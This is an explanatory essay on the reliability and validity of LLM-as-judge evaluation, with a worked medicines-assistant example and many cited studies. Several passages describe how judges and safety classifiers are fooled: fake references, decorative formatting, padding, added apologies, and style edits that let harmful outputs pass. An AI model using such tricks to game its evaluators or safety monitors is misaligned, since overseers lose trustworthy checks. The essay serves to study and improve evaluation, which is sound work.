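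The programs are also easy to change and inspect, since anyone who can read Python can see why an answer scored well. But they often reward surface features. The rubric for factual accuracy relies on "indicators" such as citations, names, dates and numbers, because a short program can't check a fact. When Huang and colleagues added fake or irrelevant references to one of two equally good answers, the programs' verdict changed in 20% of cases, compared with 13% for a small model judge, Qwen2.5-7B. A program like this might give the medicines assistant's draft credit for citing a leaflet that doesn't exist.

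A coding agent then edited the programs to ignore such features, which reduced the share of changed verdicts to 17%. Similar edits for decorative formatting reduced the share from 23% to 14%, but the decorated answer then won slightly more often, in 53% of cases instead of 49%. Readable code makes a bias easier to find, but editing the code may not remove it.

PAJAMA can also pass uncertain pairs to a model judge. It treats a pair as uncertain when the programs disagree or their combined verdict is close to even. Accuracy then depends on how good the judge is:

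| Model judge | 3% of pairs sent | 42% sent | All sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 77.3% | 66.9% | 48.1% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 77.9% | 81.0% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.2% | 84.8% | 87.7% |

In Huang and colleagues' full results, accuracy peaked when between 32% and 42% of pairs went to the judge for only five of the 20 judges listed, although they report this pattern for most of the smaller judges. Those five score between 75% and 82% alone, so they are about as accurate as the programs. Accuracy was highest with the seven weakest judges when no more than 13% of pairs went to the judge, and with the eight strongest when every pair did.

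An operator therefore shouldn't adopt 40% as a target. If the judge is about as accurate as the programs but makes different mistakes, dividing the work between them can be more accurate than using either alone. If the judge is clearly better, each pair left to the programs lowers accuracy somewhat, and the reason to keep the programs is speed. Sending Qwen2.5-14B only 42% of the pairs lowered accuracy by three points and made the system more than twice as fast. These figures all come from choosing between two answers, so they don't show how well such programs would detect a missing kidney warning.

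### Rules first, then a model judge

Many systems apply rules first and send only the remaining cases to a model judge. A rule that can only fail answers can produce false fails but not false passes, and the reverse is true of a rule that can only pass them. The judge can't correct these mistakes because it never receives the answers that a rule has already passed or failed.

*InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) uses 17 scripted conversations to test chatbots that support people caring for relatives. Its rules automatically fail an answer for any of four faults: missing an explicit sign of crisis such as "I want to die", giving medical advice, giving harmful information, or encouraging emotional dependence on the chatbot. To detect medical advice, a program first searches for patterns such as "this sounds like" followed by a diagnosis. A model judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then looks for subtler violations,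 such as a treatment suggestion phrased as a polite question.

One worked example shows why the second layer matters. A chatbot earns 95 out of 100 for handling a crisis and 90 for respecting the carer's circumstances, then recommends spacing a patient's doses 8 to 12 hours apart. That recommendation reduces the score to zero, but none of the paper's example patterns would match it.

According to Madad, the patterns catch 60% to 70% of violations, and the layered design needs about 40% fewer judge calls with equivalent accuracy. The saving is plausible, but the accuracy claim has little support because the comparison with human experts had only been planned.

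The patterns can also fail good answers. One example, "you have" followed by a medical condition, is meant to catch a diagnosis. In the medicines assistant, this pattern would match "If you have kidney disease, do not take Medicine A", so the operator would automatically fail drafts for including the required warning. The operator should therefore fail drafts automatically only when a match is nearly conclusive, and send drafts with weaker matches to the judge.

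*ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) uses a rule mainly to pass answers. It tests what happens when a chatbot's main provider fails mid-conversation and another company's model takes over. The user states a fact early on, such as a preference for Thai food, and asks about it after the switch. A program passes the reply if it contains the expected fact word for word, ignoring capitalization. Replies with an error marker fail, and GPT-4o judges the rest.

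The shortcut treats an exact match as unambiguous, so it would pass "I can't tell whether you said Thai or Italian" because that response contains the right word. To check the scoring, the researchers compared GPT-4o's verdicts with 20 labels they wrote by hand, and 19 matched. With so few labels, GPT-4o's true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 99%. The comparison also did not test the shortcut.

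Another part of the experiment gives the shortcut better support. In 750 trials, the replacement model received only the user's last question, without the fact, so any pass would almost certainly have been false. None of the replies passed. The expected facts were often invented words or specific dates, which a model is unlikely to produce by accident. The medicines assistant, however, works from the leaflet, so a draft that misreads the leaflet may well repeat its words and so pass the check.

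For the kidney warning, it is therefore safer to let a rule fail drafts than pass them. A draft that never mentions kidneys in any form almost certainly lacks the warning, so a program can fail it and send the rest to the judge. How much this helps depends on which drafts the judge gets wrong. Suppose 100 drafts lack the warning, 60 of them never mention kidneys, and the judge alone would pass 30 of the 100. If those 30 mistakes are spread evenly across the 100 drafts, the rule prevents 18 of them. If the judge already fails all 60 drafts that never mention kidneys, the rule prevents no mistakes and only saves the cost of judging those drafts. The operator can check how much the rule would help by running it on bad drafts that the judge is known to have passed.

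## Would the evaluator give the same score again?

A model judge, unlike a rule-based check, may give the same draft a different verdict on another run with the same rubric and prompt. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements give the same score. If a draft without the kidney warning fails on Monday and passes on Tuesday, one verdict is wrong, and the operator can't tell which from the scores alone.

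How much it matters that scores change when the same outputs are scored again depends on the decision. Random changes in both directions largely cancel out in an average over hundreds of outputs, but they still reverse individual verdicts. If most scores shift in the same direction, the average shifts too, and scoring more outputs doesn't correct it.

| What changes | Effect on a single output | Effect on an average |
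|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the operator repeats the request) | Can reverse a borderline verdict | Usually small |
| Order of two answers, or of the criteria | Can reverse a verdict | Can shift it, unless the operator balances the order |
| Wording of the prompt | Can reverse a verdict | Negligible for some rewordings, several points for others |
| Judge model | Often reverses a verdict | Anything from negligible to very large |
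| The provider's model, behind the same name | As for a new judge model, but without warning | As for a new judge model, but without warning |

### Repeating the same request

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) measured the first kind of variation on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' answers to difficult requests. Yorke kept 500 requests and both sets of answers fixed and used one exact version of GPT-4.1 as the judge. Yorke set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, to zero. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, and Yorke averaged its verdicts to record a win for one model, a win for the other, or a tie.

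Three runs with nothing changed gave average scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. Yet on average, 21.2% of the outcomes changed between any two runs. Of the 105 that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the average score changed little. Most changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of requests switched from one winner to the other. Close calls changed most often, with 43% of outcomes changing where a separate run had shown no preference, compared with about 5% where it had shown a strong one.

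Yorke chose two models of nearly equal strength, which produces many close calls, so 21% is probably high for ordinary use. Yorke also cites work by Ayyagari in which between 0.13% and 9.7% of four judges' verdicts changed across ten runs. In the medicines assistant, a draft with the warning "check with your doctor if you have a long-term condition" is more likely to pass on one run and fail on the next than a draft with "do not take this if you have kidney disease", which should get a stable verdict.

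Small changes in the average score can still affect which version a team chooses. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, repeated its judge-based measurements ten times on 200 items per task. The uncertainty was small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as large as the gap between neighbours in the ranking. In Yorke's three runs of an unchanged evaluation, the same model ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28. A team that adopts a new version because it scored one point higher may be responding to noise in the judge's scores.

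### How 93% agreement can hide unstable failures

Suppose the medicines team runs its judge twice on the same 100 drafts.

| | Run 2 passes | Run 2 fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Run 1 passes** | 91 | 4 |
| **Run 1 fails** | 3 | 2 |

Percent agreement is the share of outputs that get the same verdict both times, here 93%. The average is also stable, with pass rates of 95% and 94%. But of the nine drafts that failed in at least one run, only two failed in both. Run 2 passed three of the five drafts that run 1 had failed. If failed drafts go to a pharmacist, which drafts the pharmacist sees depends mostly on which run the team uses.

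Cohen's kappa (κ) adjusts for the agreement that two sets of verdicts would reach by chance. If *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Run 1 passed 95% of the drafts and run 2 passed 94%, so two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same pass rates would agree this often:

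*pₑ* = (0.95 × 0.94) + (0.05 × 0.06) = 0.896

κ = (0.93 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896) ≈ 0.33

Kappa is low because failures are rare. When nearly every draft passes, two runs would agree on most drafts even if their failures were assigned at random. Chance alone would produce 89.6% agreement, and the two runs achieved only 3.4 of the remaining 10.4 percentage points. If about half the drafts were bad, and both runs passed the same 47 drafts and failed the same 46, with the same seven disagreements, agreement would still be 93%, but kappa would be 0.86.

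Kappa therefore depends on how common failures are as well as on the judge, so a team should report the four counts beside it. Kappa is also imprecise with so few failures. If run 2 had failed one more of the drafts that run 1 failed, kappa would have been 0.47. To find out whether the judge fails the same drafts each time, the team needs a test set with many more bad drafts than ordinary use supplies.

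Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, recommend reporting kappa for every judge. They tested 21 judges from nine providers on three sets of paired answers, collecting about 541,000 judgments at temperature zero. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons labelled by experts, JudgeBench has 350 items where one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51.

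Norman and colleagues attribute this gap of 34 to 41 points to chance agreement, but that can't be the whole explanation. Even if chance agreement were 50%, a match rate of 85% would give a kappa of 0.70, a gap of only 15 points. The two measures also differ because the match rate leaves out comparisons that the experts called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. The paper also says that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but the two examples above show that lopsided labels raise it. The advice to report kappa is still sound, but the size of the gap doesn't measure how much of the judges' success was luck.

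### The order of answers and criteria

A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of its position. Norman and colleagues tested 17 of their judges for this by swapping the answers. The swap changed an average of 10% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, but the judges differed widely. The researchers also ran each comparison three to five times and measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle more than two runs.

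| Judge | MT-Bench: alpha between runs | MT-Bench: changed by swapping | JudgeBench: alpha between runs | JudgeBench: changed by swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.979 | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.915 | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 0.896 | 38.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.978 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.974 | 2.2% |

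Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on both collections, but it was also among the most sensitive to the order of the answers. A judge can be both, since one that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable and useless. High repeatability is therefore weak evidence for a judge unless the team has also tested it with the order swapped.

More capable judges are generally more consistent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared eight judges: four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs of answers, swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts. It changed 12% to 15% of verdicts for the MiniMax models, including 14.7% for the newest release, M2.7.

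The medicines assistant scores one draft at a time, so there is no second answer to swap, but the order of the criteria could still affect the scores if the judge scores all five in one call. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 score short science answers against ten-item checklists. The judge was wrong on 14.4% of first-listed items, compared with 4.7% of items overall. Zhu didn't vary the order, so the first items may have been harder. An operator can test whether order matters by shuffling the criteria and rescoring the same drafts, or avoid the problem by making a separate call for each criterion.

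### Rewording the prompt

Yorke also tried seven other versions of the judge's instructions. To separate the effect of the wording from ordinary noise, Yorke subtracted the share of outcomes that changed when each version ran twice. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes, 6.7 percentage points more than reruns did. The average score moved by only half a point, so a team that monitored only the average would have missed the effect.

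Asking for only the verdict, without reasoning, had a much larger effect. It changed 41.6% of outcomes, 28.2 points more than reruns did, and lowered the average by 4.1 points, mainly because the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The verdict-only prompt also dropped instructions to look for errors and write a reference answer, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause. It was far more repeatable than the original, and only 5.6% of its outcomes changed on a rerun. A team choosing between the two prompts on repeatability alone would pick this one, but Yorke had no correct labels to show that its verdicts were any better.

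Zhu proposes measuring how much a judge's verdicts depend on the prompt's wording by scoring the same answers under several paraphrases of the instructions, with the checklist unchanged, and calculating how much of the variation comes from the paraphrasing. Rerunning one prompt can't measure this. In simulations the method worked even for a judge that always gave the same verdicts under a fixed prompt. But estimates from three paraphrases varied widely, so a team would want more than three.

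### A different judge, or a new version of the same one

When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average moved by only 0.2 points, but 38% of outcomes changed, about twice as many as in a repeat with the same model. Switching between other models can move the average much more. In Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), 12 models scored 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays from 0 to 1,000, and the harshest model's average was 219 points below the most lenient model's. All 12 had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because correlation is unaffected by a constant difference in harshness. With a fixed pass mark, however, two judges with similar correlations can pass very different numbers of essays.

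Sunkavalli's breakdown of the variation in scores helps show which parts a team can correct. Differences in overall harshness between judges accounted for 17%, and a team can remove much of that by rescaling each judge's scores against human-scored essays. Another 14% came from judges disagreeing about particular essays, which no overall adjustment can fix. Repeated runs of the same judge accounted for only 8%.

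New versions of a model can differ as much as different models do. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted the average score by more than chance would explain:

| Change of judge | Shift in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

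If a school had upgraded its judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good year groups, its records would have shown a fall of 133 points. A newer or larger judge is not necessarily more accurate. Yang and colleagues tested 18 steps between neighbouring sizes or releases across their datasets and found only two statistically reliable gains, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next. A judge that does well on one task may not do well on another. Among the 21 judges Norman and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

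Those were all named versions, and an operator can choose when to adopt them. A provider can also change the model behind a name that the operator keeps using. Norman and colleagues warn about such silent updates but did not measure them, and direct evidence is scarce. Yorke's data allow one indirect check. GPT-4.1 judged the same answers in May and again in August under a general name that doesn't fix the version. About 19% of outcomes changed, no more than between same-day runs of a fixed version in October. This comparison shows no sign of a consequential update in that case, but it is weak evidence about other models or periods.

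Specifying an exact model version is the obvious precaution, but it works only while the provider offers that version. One provider cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 in the middle of Sunkavalli's study. Sunkavalli also recommends keeping a fixed set of essays and rescoring them regularly. In tests, comparing the old and new versions' scores on 20 such essays was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the 19-point shift needed about 100 essays.

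A pass-or-fail verdict carries less information than a score out of 1,000, so the medicines team would need a larger set of drafts, most of which should lack a required warning. Suppose an update reduced the share of these bad drafts that the judge catches from 70% to 60%. With 20 bad drafts, the judge would catch 12 on average instead of 14, and the team could easily mistake that drop for chance.

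### Three statistics that describe the answers as much as the judge

Some teams borrow reliability statistics from classical test theory, the methods that exam boards use to assess their tests. Zhu shows that three of these statistics, which are attractive because they need only one run of the judge and no correct labels, do not isolate the judge's performance. The study used constructed answers, so Zhu knew the correct verdict on every checklist item and could calculate each statistic twice, once from the judge's verdicts and once from the correct ones. If a statistic measured the judge's accuracy, the correct verdicts would get a perfect score.

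**KR-20** measures whether an answer that earns one point on a checklist is likely to earn others. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. In simulations with the judge's error rate held constant, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. If nearly all the medicines assistant's drafts are equally good, KR-20 will be low even with a perfect judge.

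The dependability index, Φ(λ), compares the squared distances of the answers' underlying scores from the pass mark with those of their observed scores. It runs from 0 to 1, so a reader can easily mistake it for the probability of a correct decision. With a pass mark of five items out of ten, the judge's decisions were right 92.8% of the time, but the index was 0.60. For the correct verdicts, it was 0.54.

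Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten items as a sample from a larger pool and estimates the probability that an answer's pass-or-fail result would match its result on the whole pool. At the same pass mark, this was 0.81 for the judge and 0.78 for the correct verdicts. The measure suits an exam whose questions could have been different. But the kidney warning is a fixed requirement, and the operator needs to know whether the judge was right about it.

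Error rates against correct labels do describe the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 credited 10.4% of the items missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present. None of the three statistics would have revealed this leniency, which matters most when the missing item is a required warning. The figures come from one judge and 180 answers, and exclude 30 other answers because Zhu's program could not read the judge's replies.

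### What the usual remedies remove

Setting the temperature to zero removes much of the variation between runs, though how much depends on the model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering it from 1 to 0 reduced the share of verdicts that flipped from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The paper suggests that the remaining flips come from rounding differences and from how providers batch requests. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) repeated the scoring of 15 Thai bar-exam answers three times at temperature zero. Claude 4.6 Opus was almost perfectly consistent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro varied somewhat. A stable verdict at temperature zero can also hide a close call, because the operator no longer sees that the judge might have given a different verdict.

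Averaging repeated runs reduces random variation, but it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Sunkavalli found that one or two runs gave a reasonably stable essay score, but that even after averaging three, most judges were less accurate than a second trained human marker. Yang and colleagues had each judge vote several times at a temperature of 0.7. The errors of repeated votes had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's, where 1 means that the votes are always right or wrong together. So extra votes barely changed the accuracy.

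Swapping the order and averaging the two verdicts cancels a consistent preference for one position, but it takes twice as many evaluations. It doesn't remove the variation between runs. Yorke's outcomes already combined both orders, and a fifth of them still changed.

A panel of different models helps only as far as its members make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. If *k* is the number of judges and *φ̄* the average correlation between their errors, the panel is worth this many independent votes:

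*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ̄*)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as fewer than three. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best member alone on 71.8%. On two similar collections, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. People disagreed on many of the items, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But Kohli also found about two effective votes when the judges chose between pairs of chatbot answers.

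Shared errors also weaken the unanimous vote that looked so effective for a required warning. In the earlier example, each of three judges passed 30% of the bad drafts and 90% of the good ones. Yang and colleagues' statistical model for correlated votes, which predicted their own panels' accuracy well, gives these results for the same three judges:

| Correlation between the judges' errors | Bad drafts passed by majority | Bad drafts passed unanimously | Good drafts passed unanimously |
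|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 22% | 3% | 73% |
| 0.39 (as in Kohli's panel) | 28% | 12% | 81% |
| 0.95 (like one Qwen3 model asked three times) | 30% | 28% | 89% |

If the judges are as correlated as Kohli's, the unanimous panel passes four times as many bad drafts as it would with independent judges. Asking one model three times is hardly better than asking it once. Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never have been wrong together.

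Choosing models from different companies does not reliably solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten openly available judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that judges still shared errors when they differed in model family, prompt style or training run. A team that wants a second opinion on the kidney warning therefore has to measure how often the second judge passes the bad drafts that the first one missed. A pharmacist, or a rule that looks for any mention of kidneys, may catch more of those drafts than another language model.

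## Does the score measure the quality it is named after?

The medicines team's judge could give the same verdicts on every run, whatever the order of the criteria or the wording of the prompt, and still be wrong about "Includes every required warning". It may be responding to something that often accompanies warnings, such as a long answer or a cautious tone. Validity is the extent to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the stated quality, for the stated use.

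Validity is therefore a property of how a judge's scores are interpreted, not of the judge itself. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes this view from Samuel Messick's work on educational measurement. A judge accurate enough to compare two versions of the assistant may not be accurate enough to clear a single draft.

| Kind of validity | What it concerns | Question for the medicines assistant |
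|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the rubric covers everything that matters | Could an answer meet all five criteria and still be unsafe for someone who takes a second medicine? |
| Construct | Whether the score follows the named quality or something associated with it | Does the verdict change when someone removes the kidney warning and alters nothing else? |
| Criterion | Whether the score agrees with an outside standard | Do pharmacists accept the drafts that the judge passes? |
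| Consequences of use | What happens when people act on the score | Do drafts fill up with so many warnings that users stop reading them? |

In "criterion validity", the criterion is an outside standard, such as a pharmacist's decision, not an item in a rubric. Evidence for one kind of validity can't replace evidence for another. For example, a judge could agree with pharmacists on all five criteria in a rubric that omits drug interactions.

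### Four assumptions behind model judges

The position paper *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers adopted model judges before anyone had properly examined their validity. It draws on other people's experiments and identifies four assumptions in the research: that model judges can stand in for human judgement, are capable evaluators, can handle evaluation at any scale, and are cheap.

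The usual support for the first assumption is a correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings. This correlation supports the assumption only to the extent that the people and the judge rated the same thing. Chehbouni and colleagues examined how researchers use SummEval, a popular collection of human-rated summaries. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored fluency from 1 to 5. They were told to consider whether individual sentences were grammatical and well written. Of three later papers that tested model judges against these ratings, one gave the judge that definition, one wrote its own, and one gave none. The judges scored summaries one at a time or in pairs, on scales ranging from 1–3 to 1–100. A high correlation in such a test shows that the two sets of scores rise and fall together, but they may not measure the same idea of fluency.

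A model can be a capable evaluator only if it follows the rubric. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work by Hu and others in which model judges often applied a different definition of a criterion from the one in the prompt, and mixed up separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. If the medicines judge mixes up qualities in this way, a clumsily written draft could lose the point for warnings as well as the point for clarity. The judge's written explanation may still look plausible, but this kind of plausibility, which measurement specialists call face validity, is the weakest kind of evidence.

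The assumptions about scale and cost have more to do with the consequences of using automated scores. When developers use closely related models to write training data, train a system and score it, the score may rise because the system has learned the scoring model's biases. An automated verdict costs less than a person's, but that price excludes the harm from wrong verdicts, the energy the models use, and the work annotators lose. These concerns are reasonable, but the paper doesn't measure how large these effects are.

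### Edits that should change the verdict and edits that should not

Most tests of judges check whether a verdict stays the same when it should, for example by changing the layout of an answer and counting how many verdicts change. A judge that passed every answer would get a perfect score on such a test, so Chen and colleagues also require the verdict to change after a small edit that alters the quality being scored.

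If *J*(*x*) is the judge's verdict on a text *x*, and *Tx* is the text after an edit *T*, the test produces two numbers:

invariance *S* = the share of harmless edits after which *J*(*Tx*) = *J*(*x*)

responsiveness *R* = the share of meaning-changing edits after which *J*(*Tx*) ≠ *J*(*x*)

A good judge scores close to 1 on both. A judge that passes everything has *S* = 1 and *R* = 0, and one that changes its verdict after any edit has *S* = 0 and *R* = 1. Both judges are useless, but averaging *S* and *R* would give each 0.5, so the two numbers have to stay separate. Responsiveness means little without invariance, because an erratic judge changes many verdicts by chance.

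Chen and colleagues applied the test to one quality, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Their procedure had four steps:

1. A language model edited a sentence in one specified way, such as removing the word "may".
2. A model from a different family checked that the facts and approximate length were unchanged and that only the intended feature had moved.
3. Three people compared the two sentences, without knowing which was the edited one, and decided whether one claimed more than the evidence allowed. The researchers kept an edit only if most of the annotators confirmed its intended effect, and dropped any type of edit on which the annotators agreed less than 75% of the time.
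4. Seven judges that had played no part in the editing or checking graded the sentences. The researchers converted grades into verdicts with a cut-off for each judge, chosen so that it kept its verdict after at least 90% of the harmless edits.

Human annotators confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the claim, but only 96 of the 190 meant to be harmless. On the confirmed edits, the judges' average invariance was 0.945 and their average responsiveness was 0.319. They kept their verdicts after nearly all the harmless edits, but also after about two-thirds of the edits that overstated a claim.

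| Edit | Illustration | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Changes how much the claim covers** | | |
| Stronger quantifier | "some patients" becomes "all patients" | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighbouring field | "in this clinic" becomes "in clinics and hospitals" | 44.5% |
| One observation becomes a general rule | "reduced pain" becomes "reduces pain" | 35.8% |
| Wider population | "adults under 50" becomes "adults" | 29.9% |
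| **Changes how firmly the claim commits** | | |
| Condition removed | "when taken with food" disappears | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added | "reduces" becomes "substantially reduces" | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | "may reduce" becomes "reduces" | 21.0% |
| **Harmless** | | |
| Reordering, change of register, change of format | | 2.9% to 8.4% |

All seven judges detected changes in coverage more often than changes in firmness, with average detection rates of 38% and 26%. This is worrying for the medicines assistant, because "do not take" and "you may want to avoid" differ mainly in firmness. But the study tested claims that became too strong, so the team would have to test for itself whether judges detect warnings that become too weak.

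The judges differed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to 56% of the meaning-changing edits and Llama 4 Scout to 9%. But Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the least repeatable of the seven judges, with 41% agreement when it graded the same texts again, compared with 97% for Llama 4 Scout. A team that chose its judge by repeatability would have preferred Llama 4 Scout, even though it missed most of the changes in meaning.

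The exact value of 0.319 depends on the researchers' choices. A less strict cut-off would have raised responsiveness and lowered invariance, and a judge that noticed a change might still have given both sentences the same grade on a coarse scale. The invariance figure covers only three types of harmless edit. The researchers excluded the two types that made sentences longer because the annotators could not agree that these edits preserved the meaning, so the result doesn't show whether padding changes judges' grades. The abstract also describes how instructing a model to be accurate affects the two kinds of overclaiming, but the results section lists that experiment as not yet done.

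The method is easy to reuse. The team could take 100 drafts that contain the kidney warning and make two edited copies of each. In the harmless copy, "Do not take Medicine A if you have kidney disease" might become "If you have kidney disease, do not take Medicine A". In the harmful copy, it might become "Take care with Medicine A if you have kidney disease", or the warning might apply only to people on dialysis. A pharmacist would confirm that the harmless copy is still acceptable and the harmful one is not. The share of harmful copies that the judge fails estimates its specificity for subtle faults, which are harder to spot than a missing sentence.

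### How far surface features can go

Teams usually validate a judge by comparing its choices with existing labels. Chen and colleagues tested how much such a comparison can show by training simple programs to predict which of two answers was labelled as better, using only features such as length, punctuation and formatting. On four public collections of paired answers, the programs matched 55% to 67% of the labels, where guessing would match 50%.

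The highest figure, 67.4%, was for the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge that matched 80% of those votes would beat guessing by 30 points, but a program that understands nothing beats it by 17. Agreement of 80% is therefore less impressive than it looks, although the result doesn't prove that judges rely on surface features.

Removing such clues is difficult. RewardBench tried to keep judges from gaining an advantage by favouring longer answers, but the released collection favours shorter ones, so a program that always picks the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench came closest to chance, at 54.7%, because it includes each answer in three styles. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the length clue in MT-Bench may reflect a real preference for longer answers to open-ended questions. That explanation doesn't apply when the criterion is whether a draft contains a warning. If the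 good drafts in a team's calibration set are longer than the bad ones, a judge that merely counts words will appear to detect warnings.

### Verdicts that the rubric alone predicts

A verdict should depend on the answer as well as the criterion. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this by trying to predict verdicts without the answers. They had a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, apply HealthBench's physician-written criteria to answers from four models. They then trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion's text alone, and tested it on criteria it had not seen.

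The classifier's raw accuracy, 83% to 90%, is a poor guide because most verdicts were the same, and always predicting the most common one would be right 78% to 89% of the time. Balanced accuracy is more informative because it averages accuracy on passes and accuracy on fails, so always predicting the same verdict scores 0.50. The paper reports balanced accuracies of 0.80 to 0.88. The recall figures beside them, which appear to measure the same thing, are only 0.70 to 0.80, but both ranges are well above 0.50.

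This doesn't show that the judge ignores the answers. Some criteria are easier to meet than others, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria alone. Most answers about a headache will satisfy "recommends seeing a doctor if symptoms persist", and few will satisfy a criterion that requires an exact dose for an unusual drug. To test whether the judge was responding to the answers, Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion the same and changed the answer. They had another small model, Mistral-7B, write one answer designed to meet the criterion and one designed to violate it, and they inspected the pairs.

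| What the judge did | Share of 493 pairs |
|---|---|
| Passed the good answer and failed the bad one | 37.7% |
| Passed both | 21.7% |
| Failed both | 22.7% |
| Failed the good answer and passed the bad one | 17.8% |

Tossing a coin for each answer would put 25% of the pairs in each row. Combining rows of the table shows that the judge passed 59% of the answers designed to meet the criterion and 40% of those designed to violate it. An operator could hardly use such a judge to decide which answers to release.

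In another experiment, Mistral-7B reversed the criterion while the answer stayed the same. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for answers from Google's Gemma and 32.2% for answers from Llama. Usually the judge decided that the answer met neither version, as in 82% of the Gemma cases. Some of these verdicts may be right, because an answer that gives no number meets neither "recommends six tablets" nor "recommends eight tablets". But an answer must meet either "mentions kidney disease" or "does not mention kidney disease", so a judge that rejects both has made a mistake.

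These experiments tested one small, old judge, and a model of similar size wrote the test material, so some of the failures may come from badly made pairs. A current large model would probably do much better. The reversal is still a useful check before a team relies on any judge, because it takes an afternoon to run and a bad result is hard to explain away.

### Length and polish

Early model judges clearly favoured long answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), which reviews this research, cites studies in which GPT-4 favoured the longer of two comparably good answers. More recent measurements differ on how much of this preference remains. Norman and colleagues found an effect below 0.011 in all 21 of their judges and contrast this with figures of 20% to 40% from 2023 research.

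*Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the preference for longer answers depends on the judge. When one answer was a padded version of the other, three of five judges clearly preferred the padded one, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 means no preference. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and a Claude model preferred the shorter answer, at −0.12. When the longer answer was complete and the shorter one was cut off, all five chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. The two studies measured the preference in different ways, so they don't necessarily conflict. A team can't assume that its own judge is unaffected by length, or know in advance whether it favors longer or shorter answers.

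Style can also influence judges independently of length. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), minor changes that left harmful outputs just as harmful raised the share that a safety judge passed by as much as 24 percentage points. Chehbouni and colleagues cite an experiment in which an added apology led safety judges to classify unsafe text as harmless. In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Alvarez-Arenas and others in which long answers kept their high scores even when paired with unrelated questions. A polite, well-organised draft from the medicines assistant might similarly get credit for a warning it doesn't contain.

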